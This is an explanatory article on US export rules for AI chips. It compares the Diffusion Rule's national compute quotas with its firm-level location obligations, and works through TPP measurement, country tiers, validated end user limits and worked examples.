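# Geographic location rules for AI compute: national quotas versus firm-level obligations

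## AI chips, computing capacity and the reasons for controlling where they go

Geographic location rules for AI compute, or computing capacity, are government rules about where the chips that train and run artificial intelligence may be located and who may own or use them. These rules can apply to countries or to companies. A national quota sets a fixed limit on the AI computing capacity that may be exported to one country. A firm-level location obligation requires a company to keep at least, or no more than, a stated share of its own capacity in certain places.

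In January 2025, the United States put both national quotas and firm-level obligations into a single regulation, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, wrote the rule, never enforced it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. As a result, nobody has seen either instrument work at scale, and most claims about them rest on the rule's wording or on forecasts.

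### Chips, data centres and why quantity matters

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, the arithmetic that neural networks need. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, is the usual yardstick; Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei make competing chips. An AI data centre is a building or campus that holds thousands of these chips, with fast links between them and the power and cooling to keep them running. Amazon built one such campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the campus has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. It has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it as the largest AI data centre.

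Developers need chips both to train models and to run them. Training sets a model's internal numbers by running vast amounts of data through it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 H100s would take a little under five months to do the job, and 1,000 would take about 40 years. Training compute for the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so the number of chips needed to train one keeps rising. Running a finished model for users, called inference, takes far less computation per request, but a popular service handles requests constantly, and its total need grows with its number of customers.

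Chips are also scarce. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls chip production a "binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing capacity and concludes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage over where each chip goes. Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, while the large data centres that house chips take years to plan and build. Epoch AI tracks the biggest ones through satellite images and building permits.

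US policy has pursued two aims with this leverage, and they call for different rules. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's analysis, describes the Diffusion Rule as an attempt both to limit what adversaries can obtain and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Denying chips to China depends on controlling who ends up using them. The second aim concerns the share of data centres in each place, so it would remain an issue even if no chip ever reached a hostile buyer. The rules also affect other governments. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states", whose access the producers can cut off at short notice.

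### Why US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips never pass through an American factory. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that companies package nearly all of them in Taiwan. The United States claims authority over these chips through the foreign direct product rule, a provision of its Export Administration Regulations that treats certain foreign-made goods as American.

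*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the regulation, sets out two tests for applying the provision. A foreign-made chip falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself the direct product of such technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and manufacturing tools, so in practice the second test covers almost any chip powerful enough to matter. The Diffusion Rule extended the provision to chips going to "any location worldwide", and BIS kept that reach when it rescinded most of the rest of the rule.

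US jurisdiction also continues after the first sale. The regulations cover the initial export, later shipments from one foreign country to another (reexports), and transfers to a new party within the same country (in-country transfers). A data centre in Malaysia may therefore need US government permission to sell its chips to a neighbouring company.

Legal reach would have little effect if buyers could easily get chips elsewhere, but for now they mostly cannot. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists research estimating that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

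### Total processing performance

A rule that limits computing capacity needs a unit, because a count of chips would treat an old processor and a new one alike. The US unit is total processing performance (TPP). A technical note in the regulation's entry for advanced chips, 3A090, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of two because each step consists of one multiplication and one addition. Manufacturers usually count these as two operations in their advertised speeds, so with their figures the formula becomes trillions of operations per second times bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer digits makes calculations faster but less precise. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest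 value the formula gives. The note also excludes the inflated speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" data, in which the chip skips zeros.

Nvidia's specification for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, which gives the same TPP.

By January 2026, the newer B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI chip revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Its successor, Rubin, has only recently begun to ship. The fastest version of the B300 performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 40,000, and about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, for a TPP of 60,000, which is the figure that counts because it is higher.

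TPP can be added across chips, so the same unit can measure the capacity of a shipment, a data centre or a country. Since the totals run into the billions, writers often divide by the H100's 15,800 and give the result in H100-equivalents. One B300 is about 3.8 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's statistics on the world's chips, *AI Chip Owners*, compare chips by their 8-bit speed alone, which makes a B300 worth only about 2.5 H100s. A stock of B300s therefore looks a third smaller in Epoch AI's figures than it would if a regulator counted it in TPP.

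Neither conversion captures everything that makes a chip useful. Running a model depends heavily on memory and on the speed of the links between chips, and TPP leaves both out. According to one analysis in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### Licences, exceptions and country groups

An export licence is a government permit for a particular transaction. The seller applies, names the buyer and the use, and waits for approval. A licence exception lets sellers ship without applying if they meet stated conditions. The Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders, which let a single recipient take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s or fewer than 450 B300s.

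When a seller does have to apply for a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the reviewer's starting point. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason against, and under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Case-by-case review has no stated presumption either way. Kirkland & Ellis (2025), another law firm, described the policy after BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule as a presumption of denial for some applications and a presumption of approval for the rest. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This changed which sales a company could hope to make, without requiring a new law or a new list of goods.

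The Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three groups, which commentators often call tiers:

- Partner countries (tier 1) are the United States and 18 allies. Ten are in the European Union: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight are the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Partner countries faced almost no limits.
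- Arms-embargoed countries (tier 3) are those in the regulation's Country Group D:5, among them China, Russia and Iran. The rules treat Macau the same way. The strictest controls applied here.
- Middle-group countries (tier 2) are all the others, from India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to Switzerland, Poland and Israel. The national quotas were for them.

These groups applied to companies as well as territory. The exception allowing nearly unlimited shipments to partner countries covered only recipients that were headquartered in a partner country and whose ultimate parent was too, so a Saudi-owned data centre in Germany did not qualify. A subsidiary of a Chinese company counted as Chinese wherever it was located.

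### Four meanings of "where compute is"

The German example illustrates a recurring difficulty. A chip has one physical location, but several parties, possibly from different countries, can control or use it. BIS's guidance on the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, acknowledges that one party may own the building, another may own the chips, others may provide security, and another may use the computing power.

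Suppose a company from Singapore buys chips, installs them in Malaysia, hires an American firm to run the site, and rents the capacity to an AI developer in Beijing. One could defensibly locate this compute in Singapore, Malaysia, the United States or China, and each kind of rule is based on a different one of these answers or a different combination of them.

| Meaning of location | In the example | Where it matters most |
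|---|---|---|
| Place of the chip | Malaysia | National quotas, which count capacity against the host country |
| Owner's headquarters | Singapore | Firm-level obligations, which sort companies by home country and then look at where each keeps its chips |
| Operator | United States | Security conditions for approved data centres |
| Remote user | China | The November 2026 rule, which looks at a data centre's customers |

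AI developers routinely use chips remotely. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. A developer may even use a competitor's data centre, as with Colossus 1, which Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres lists as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic. A rule based only on where chips are located would therefore miss a customer in Beijing who uses chips abroad, while a rule covering only customers would not address how much capacity Malaysia accumulates.

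### Who has the world's AI compute

The statistics also depend on which meaning is used. The newest figures by place come from a dataset that Epoch AI opened in October 2026, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% in all other countries combined. The American share is growing, and was 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to 何's account of the same data. China's share is larger, at about 18%, when measured by the number of chips, because Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips.

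An older estimate, which gives the United States 75% and China 15%, is still cited. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, printed it in February, and Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of about 90% for the two countries together is consistent with it. The same estimate appears in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The customs-based estimate is more reliable, though smuggling makes its figure for China less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

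Ownership of AI compute is as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence, since American cloud companies commonly build abroad and some of the capacity in the United States belongs to other owners, such as SpaceX. The distribution by user is different again. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the world total was above 15 million.

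All these stock figures go out of date quickly. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents. A government ceiling set in fixed units of TPP tightens relative to the market at that 2.5-fold annual pace, however generous it is at first.

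### Timeline

- October 2022: BIS imposes broad controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and tightens them in the years that follow.
- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issues the Diffusion Rule. Exporters have 120 days before they must comply with most of it.
- May 2025: On 13 May, two days before that deadline, BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule and will replace it at some later date, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. The rule stays on the books.
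- March 2026: The Commerce Department withdraws a draft of a replacement.
- November 2026: BIS issues an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in effect from 19 November. Its stated purpose, in the announcement by BIS (2026), is to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) records that it also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, the national quotas included, and puts licences based on destination, headquarters and customers in their place.

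## How a national quota works

BIS applied the Diffusion Rule's national quota, which it called a country allocation, through its licensing policy. Anyone sending advanced chips to a middle-group country needed a licence unless an exception applied. According to AGORA's copy of the regulation, licensing officers were to presume approval until the chips licensed for that country reached 790 million TPP, and to refuse applications after that. This limit, equal to about 49,900 H100s or 13,200 B300s, covered 2025 through 2027 combined.

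### The ceiling and the running total

For each country, BIS would add up every licence it had granted since the start of 2025. A licence for n chips rated at p TPP each adds n × p to the country's total, T. A new application fits under the ceiling as long as

T + n × p ≤ 790,000,000

The total covered three years without annual instalments, so a country whose buyers used all of it in 2025 would have had nothing left for 2026 or 2027. BIS planned to review the allocations for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. BIS explained in its public guidance that it gave no figures beyond 2027 because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing.

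The regulation describes the 790 million as a "permitted cumulative installed base", which suggests chips in data centres, but BIS counted the chips it had licensed. The paragraph on country allocations makes no allowance for breakage, so a chip that burned out would apparently have stayed in the count. A chip that a buyer was licensed to import but never did would also have stayed in the count. BIS tried to limit such hoarding by requiring a purchase order with each application and generally licensing no more than the quantity ordered. But the order could be conditional on the licence, so a buyer could claim part of the quota before committing any money.

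BIS gave two starting dates for the count. The guidance uses 1 January 2025, while the preamble to the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), uses the effective date, 13 January. The period from then until 15 May posed a bigger problem, because exporters did not yet have to comply and needed no licence for many middle-group countries. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) called it an open question how BIS would learn of shipments made in those months.

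Two consecutive paragraphs of the regulation conflict over companies from partner countries. The first presumes approval for any applicant based in a partner country, and the second applies the ceiling to everything bound for a middle-group country. An American company building in Malaysia falls under both. BIS's guidance resolved part of the conflict. Unless the company had validated status, its licensed chips would count toward Malaysia's ceiling, and it would compete with Malaysian buyers for the same quota.

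The regulation prescribes a "policy of denial" for applications above the ceiling. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as a presumption of denial, the phrase the regulation uses for China. A policy of denial normally leaves an applicant less room to argue for an exception than a presumption of denial does.

A government could raise its country's ceiling to as much as double, or 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), by giving assurances to the US government. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the assurances would cover export controls, clean energy and technology security. The rule includes a list for countries that had given them, but the list was empty when BIS issued the rule.

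### What escaped the count

Much of a country's AI capacity would not have counted toward its quota. Chips that arrived before 2025 were exempt, which favoured countries that had bought early. Weaker chips were also exempt, because the quota covered only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if they also had a high performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that Nvidia's H20, designed to stay below the US limits, did not use any quota. Powerful gaming processors exceed the thresholds, but a separate exception let companies ship them to middle-group countries without a licence. Another exception covered chips passing through a private company's factory or warehouse, so a country that assembles servers for export would not have used its allocation on machines bound for customers elsewhere.

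The small-order exception mattered more, because BIS would not count chips bought under it against the country's quota. Its annual limit of 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s, applied to the ultimate parent company and to purchases from all sellers combined, so a corporate group could not raise its limit by buying through subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was below the limit and notify BIS on reaching it. The seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping and give advance notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

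The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall under this exception, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The exception loosened the rules for some countries. Patel and colleagues note that buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any quantity of these chips.

The exception was also large relative to the quota. Thirty genuine companies buying the full amount would bring in 807 million TPP in a single year, more than the country's three-year allocation, even without counting shell buyers. A large economy such as India could easily supply thirty buyers, but a very small one could not, so the exception gave large countries some of the extra room they lacked under the uniform ceiling.

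Nothing sent to a validated end user counted against the national quota. Universal validated end users, the big partner-country companies approved to build in most of the world, had limits tied to their own total capacity. National validated end users had their own fixed limit.

### A quota for one company in one country

A national validated end user combined features of both instruments. Like a firm-level obligation, its limit applied to one company. Like a national quota, it was a fixed amount of TPP for one country, regardless of how much capacity the company had elsewhere. The limit rose each quarter until 2027:

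| Period | Company's ceiling in the country (million TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
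| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

As with the national quota, each figure is the total a company could hold at that point, including chips it had already installed. The company's count excluded chips that had failed, been damaged or been resold.

The oddly precise TPP figures become round, or nearly round, numbers of chips when divided by 15,825, one value for the H100's TPP. The steps are 20,000 H100s a quarter at first and 50,000 from the second quarter of 2026. The national quota and the small-order limit are very close to 50,000 and 1,700 H100s. BIS seems to have set its limits by counting H100s, a chip model then more than two years old, and converting the counts to TPP.

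In the first quarter of 2025, one validated company could hold 80% as much computing power as all the unvalidated buyers in its country combined. By the second quarter it could hold more than all of them, and by 2027 more than six times as much. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) put that last ratio at the top of its advice to clients. The regulation set no maximum number of validated companies per country, so in 2027 five of them could have held a total of 1.6 million H100s in a country with a formal allocation of 50,000. BIS therefore controlled a country's total capacity mainly by deciding which companies to approve.

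Companies from partner countries and middle-group countries could both apply for approval, but they needed a separate one for each country where they wanted to run data centres. Hughes Hubbard gives the example of a company in Mumbai that has to apply twice to run data centres in Kenya and Israel. An applicant had to meet the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and give BIS a list of its customers. Four US departments reviewed each application. One paragraph of the regulation also makes eligibility conditional on an arrangement between the company's own government and the US government, which either side could later withdraw from. Another paragraph only allows BIS to seek such assurances, so it is unclear how strictly BIS would have insisted on an arrangement.

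### An example: five buyers and one ceiling

Suppose a middle-group country has used none of its quota of 790 million TPP, and five buyers order B300s, which are 60,000 TPP each, in the following sequence.

| Buyer | Chips | Million TPP | Country's total afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company | 8,000 | 480 | 480 | Licence presumed |
| Local cloud company | 4,000 | 240 | 720 | Licence presumed |
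| Hospital network | 400 | 24 | 720 | Small order, no licence needed |
| American universal validated end user | 20,000 | 1,200 | 720 | Outside the count |
| AI start-up | 2,000 | 120 | Would be 840 | Does not fit |

The start-up can use the remaining 70 million TPP of the quota, enough for 1,166 chips. The regulation has no rule for an order that only partly fits under the ceiling, so the start-up would probably have to reduce its order and reapply, and nothing would be left for the next applicant. Each applicant could still get up to 448 chips a year under the small-order exception.

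By that point the country has received 1,944 million TPP, almost two and a half times its nominal ceiling, and BIS is refusing a domestic company an order a tenth the size of the American company's. The quota in effect limited unvalidated buyers. It would have most restricted companies that needed more than a small order and lacked the money, time or clean supply chain to become validated.

Companies drew on the quota on a first-come, first-served basis. The licensing policy did not rank applicants by need or public value, and it gave the host government no part in choosing among its own companies. Hughes Hubbard described the rule as the start of a race for the quota, in which late movers and start-ups might find none left. Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation by building one cluster of 13,000 GB300s (the server version of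 the B300) or 20,000 of the earlier GB200s, which they estimated would cost around $1 billion.

Suppose the telephone company then becomes a national validated end user in late 2026. It could expand to about 71,000 B300s, and its new chips would no longer count toward the country's quota. BIS's guidance does not make clear whether the 480 million TPP it had already used would be subtracted from the country's total. If so, the start-up could get its chips; otherwise, the telephone company's earlier purchases would still take up quota that other buyers in the country need, even though the company now had a far larger limit of its own.

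### A fixed figure and faster chips

In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS calculates how many newer chips the ceiling would allow. The 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. Assuming that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, CSIS projects that the ceiling would allow about 6,400 of the chips made in 2027. By the same arithmetic, a national validated end user's 320,000 H100s are equivalent to 84,400 GB300s.

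By BIS's measure, 13,200 GB300s do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s, so a buyer who gets fewer but faster chips does not necessarily lose computing power. But a B300's TPP rating is based on its 4-bit performance. For 8-bit work, a country that filled its quota with B300s would have only about two thirds of the speed of one that filled it with H100s. A country that bought late would therefore have used some of its quota on 4-bit performance that it might not need.

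The larger loss is in the country's position relative to others. Patel and colleagues write that a ceiling in TPP freezes a country's available computing power while chips advance elsewhere. If the world's quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, an allocation that looked adequate in January 2025 would be about a sixteenth as large relative to those additions three years later.

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for supercomputer exports and measured each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second. Companies could ship freely to the first tier, which included Western Europe and Japan. For the third, which included China, India and Russia, they needed a licence above 7,000 units for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones. Ordinary commercial processors soon approached those speeds, and the government raised the limit repeatedly,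 to 190,000 by 2002. Buyers could also link many small, uncontrolled machines into a powerful one. Congress's auditors judged the system ineffective in 2000, partly for that reason, and the government replaced the unit of measurement in 2006. The Diffusion Rule would have handled linked machines better because it added chips together, while the old system limited only the power of each machine. But it also relied on a fixed number in a fast-moving industry. The annual reviews BIS promised might have corrected for that, but only for the years after 2027.

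### Official reasons and the case against a uniform ceiling

In the preamble, BIS said the allocations would reduce the risk of diversion and encourage companies to seek validated status, which carries security conditions. It said that fixing the allocations for three years would make the market predictable, and that they would let buyers in middle-group countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". In BIS's announcement, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the overall aim was to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

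Simple arithmetic can test the training argument. According to CSIS, the rule initially set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak speed, a single cluster containing a country's full quota of 50,000 H100s would reach that in about two months. A training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take between nine and ten months, and one five times larger would take four years. The quota alone was therefore too generous at first to keep a determined country below the frontier, and within a few years it would have been too tight to allow all training below the frontier. The small-order limit fits its purpose much better. BIS described it as well below what the most advanced models require, and 1,700 H100s would need more than four and a half years to reach even 10²⁶ operations.

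CSIS instead reads the caps as an admission that the United States cannot police every data centre, so the next best option is to reduce the surplus computing power that might reach China. This better explains why the caps limit a country's total, because smugglers can collect chips from many small sites, whereas a training run needs them in one place or closely linked.

Critics found it strange to give every capped country the same limit. Rhodium Group notes that the cap was identical from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, and CSIS notes that India, Israel and Singapore shared a tier with Yemen. India's cap works out at one H100 for every 29,000 people, and Iceland's at one for every eight. CSIS judged that Malaysia had the most to lose. Its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to the latest AI chips. At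 the ratio of power to computing at Anthropic's Indiana campus, the 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap would need about 80 megawatts, less than 5% of the capacity suited to those chips.

The BIS rule made some allowance for country size. BIS called the allocations "uniform default" figures, which governments could double by giving assurances and companies could avoid by obtaining validated status. A larger economy has more companies that might qualify for that status, and more that can use the small-order exception. A uniform limit can also be defended on principle, because a cluster able to train a dangerous model is equally dangerous in a large country and a small one. A limit meant to prevent such clusters therefore need not grow with population.

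That defence would justify a uniform limit on each cluster, but the quota limited the total across all clusters. Fifty data centres with 2,000 H100s each would together hold twice a country's allocation, though none of them could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, made a similar complaint in its formal comments. BIS had written that the controls would address "only the starkest risks", and SIA replied that they covered mainstream products regardless of use or cluster size. SIA's members stood to lose sales, but the text of the country allocation supports its point about cluster size.

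A uniform ceiling is close to backwards as a guard against diversion. It would almost never bind in a country with few data centres and little local demand, which is where 50,000 H100s should arouse the most suspicion. It would bind early in India, where ordinary demand could quickly absorb that many. BIS itself wrote that risk varies between destinations and buyers. Approval below the ceiling was only a presumption, so its officers could still have refused a suspicious order, but the protection would then have come from their scrutiny of the buyer, and the ceiling would have added little. The uniform figure spared Washington some 150 separate negotiations over what each country deserved, but the critics were right that it was an arbitrary measure of both danger and need.

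### A limit that moves with US sales

A quota can also be a proportion of something else. BIS used this approach in January 2026, when it moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. The revised policy covered exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Among other conditions, BIS required the exporter to show that

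C ≤ 0.5 × U

where C is the total TPP of that chip model exported to China and Macau, and U is the total TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States for use there, from its launch to the date of the application. All chips of one model have the same TPP, so the condition amounts to one chip for China for every two that American customers have received.

If US customers had received a million H200s, exporters could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 500,000 of them would total about 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the three-year allocation that the Diffusion Rule gave a middle-group country such as Switzerland. However, applications that met the condition received only a case-by-case review, while those below a middle-group country's ceiling had a presumption of approval. Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country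 still faced a presumption of denial.

BIS's stated purpose was to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States and that exports did not take chips or factory capacity from American customers. A ratio suits that purpose better than a fixed number because it preserves an American lead in each model however large the market becomes. It did not limit China's total, because each eligible model added its own allowance and the calculation left out chips that China produced or smuggled. The ratio is easier to compute than a country's installed base because it relies on sales records, although an exporter that did not make the chips would need the manufacturer's figures to prove compliance.

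BIS issued the policy as a final rule without a comment period, effective 15 January 2026. It applied only to chip models already on sale in the United States on that date. Once American customers move on to newer chips and stop buying an old model, U stops growing, so the 50% limit for that model also becomes a fixed ceiling.

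## How a firm-level location obligation works

The Diffusion Rule's firm-level obligation was also a ratio, but it compared the chips a company had in certain places with all the chips it owned. It applied to companies with universal validated end user status, a form of approval that let them build AI data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep set shares of their computing capacity in the United States and the other partner countries. BIS never enforced the rule, so no company had to meet those shares.

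Only companies from partner countries could apply, and a single application covered every eligible country. BIS was to decide complete applications within 30 days, as appropriate. It could not add conditions of its own at that stage, but it could do so later when a company wanted to enter a particular country. The shares were therefore upper limits, and a company was not guaranteed that it could build up to them in any given country.

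### The three limits

In AGORA's copy of the regulation, the limits appear in paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10, the list of conditions for validated companies. Let T be the total TPP of the covered chips a company owns, and let x be the TPP it has in a given place. The limits are then:

- x (all countries outside the partner group) ≤ 0.25 × T
- x (any one country outside the partner group) ≤ 0.07 × T
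- x (everywhere outside the United States) ≤ 0.50 × T, for companies with US headquarters only

Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary, restates two of these limits as minimums: a company must keep at least 75% of its chips in partner countries, and an American company must keep at least 50% in the United States. The arithmetic is the same, but BIS measured shares of TPP rather than shares of chips.

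Each limit can be expressed as the number of chips a company must own elsewhere. A company needs three H100s inside the partner countries for every one outside them, and an American company needs one at home for every one abroad. The 7% limit is much more demanding, because a company needs more than 13 H100s in the rest of the world for each one in a single middle-group country.

Only American companies had to build in their home country. A Canadian cloud company could have kept three quarters of its capacity in Texas, the rest in middle-group countries, and none in Canada. Allied countries were exempt from quotas, but the rule did not ensure that their own companies would invest there.

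The wording leaves some gaps. BIS would have measured the 50% share on two reporting dates, 1 February and 1 August, so an American company could apparently have exceeded it in spring and come back below it by August. The 25% and 7% limits have no measurement date and seem to apply at all times. The 50% limit also refers to "U.S.-headquartered entities" but omits the phrase about ultimate parent companies that BIS used in most of the rule. An American group that applied through an Irish subsidiary might therefore have argued that the limit did not cover it, though BIS would probably have objected.

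### Which chips belong to the company

T includes every chip that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own, as long as the chip is above the threshold for the most advanced category. Unlike the national quota, it has no starting date, so chips from before 2025 count. It also has no exception for chips a company designs for itself, so Google's TPUs would have counted for Google if they were fast enough. Chips below the threshold are excluded from both sides of the ratio.

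Rented chips count toward their owner's total, not the renter's. This matters a great deal for AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing capacity. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and rents another 900,000 in the United States. Its T is 100,000, so it could put only 7,000 of its own chips in India, although it uses a million. But it could also rent chips in India from an approved cloud company, and those would count toward the cloud company's 7% limit. A developer that owned no chips could have run its whole service from abroad, and the chips would have counted only against its suppliers' limits.

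A company could also sell its American chips to a leasing firm and rent them back. It would still use the same chips in the same building, but its T would shrink, and so would the amount it could build overseas. The limits thus gave companies a reason to own their chips at home and rent abroad.

The owner of the chips had to apply for universal status, and BIS's one check on such arrangements was that any separate operator needed it too. Because only companies from partner countries could get universal status, an American owner could not have hired a Malaysian firm to run its Malaysian data centre. An Emirati company with national status could have hired an American operator if the operator also had national status in the Emirates. Since the Emirati company would own the chips, they would apparently not have counted toward the operator's 7% limit.

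The 50% limit in paragraph 6 covered the chips that an approved company and its corporate group owned, so Nvidia could have sold 90% of its chips abroad without breaching it. Some accounts mistakenly treat the limit as a rule about chipmakers. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* says the rule was meant to ensure that American chip companies kept at least half of their AI-related production for domestic users. This mistake is easier to make now that BIS has a separate policy that does depend on sales, a January 2026 condition that limits a chip model's exports to China to half of its US sales.

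### A company with 2 million H100-equivalents

An American company that owned 2 million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States. It could have placed up to 500,000 outside the partner countries and up to 140,000 in any one of them, or about 37,000 B300s. At 140,000 each, three countries would hold 420,000, so the company would need at least a fourth to use the full 25%. One arrangement that complies is:

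| Place | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Germany, Japan and other allies | 500,000 | 25% |
| India | 140,000 | 7% |
| Malaysia | 140,000 | 7% |
| Brazil | 140,000 | 7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 80,000 | 4% |

Although this company is below 7% in the Emirates, it cannot add any chips there because it has reached its limits of 25% outside the partner countries and 50% outside the United States. The 50% limit also prevents it from expanding in Germany. Its next chips have to go to the United States. If it installs 100,000 H100-equivalents there, it can then add about 33,000 outside the partner countries, with no more than about 9,300 of those in India.

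Buyers in the same country compete with each other under a national quota, whereas under the firm-level shares, countries compete for part of each company's 25%. If the company built in ten middle-group countries, they would average 50,000 H100-equivalents each, and the company would choose which got more. An Indian minister who wanted a larger data centre would have had to persuade the company to build less in Malaysia or Brazil, or more in its own home country.

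The share limits alone would not have prevented frontier training abroad. At 40% of peak speed, 140,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations, the rule's initial threshold for a frontier model, in about three weeks. A separate BIS condition required a validated company to get permission before training a controlled model in India or anywhere else outside the partner countries, even if the company was within its 7% limit. It also needed permission to rent chips in any location to a customer from outside the partner countries for training such a model. Outside those countries, it could still run models for users without permission, and could adapt an existing controlled model if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original.

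### Small companies and a way round the shares

Percentage limits favour companies that are already large. An American cloud company with 20,000 H100s could have had up to 5,000 (25%) outside the partner countries and up to 1,400 (7%) in any one non-partner country. The 1,400 is less than the 1,700 H100s a year that any eligible buyer could import under the small-order exception. A company would need more than about 24,300 H100s for its 7% limit to exceed a single year's small orders.

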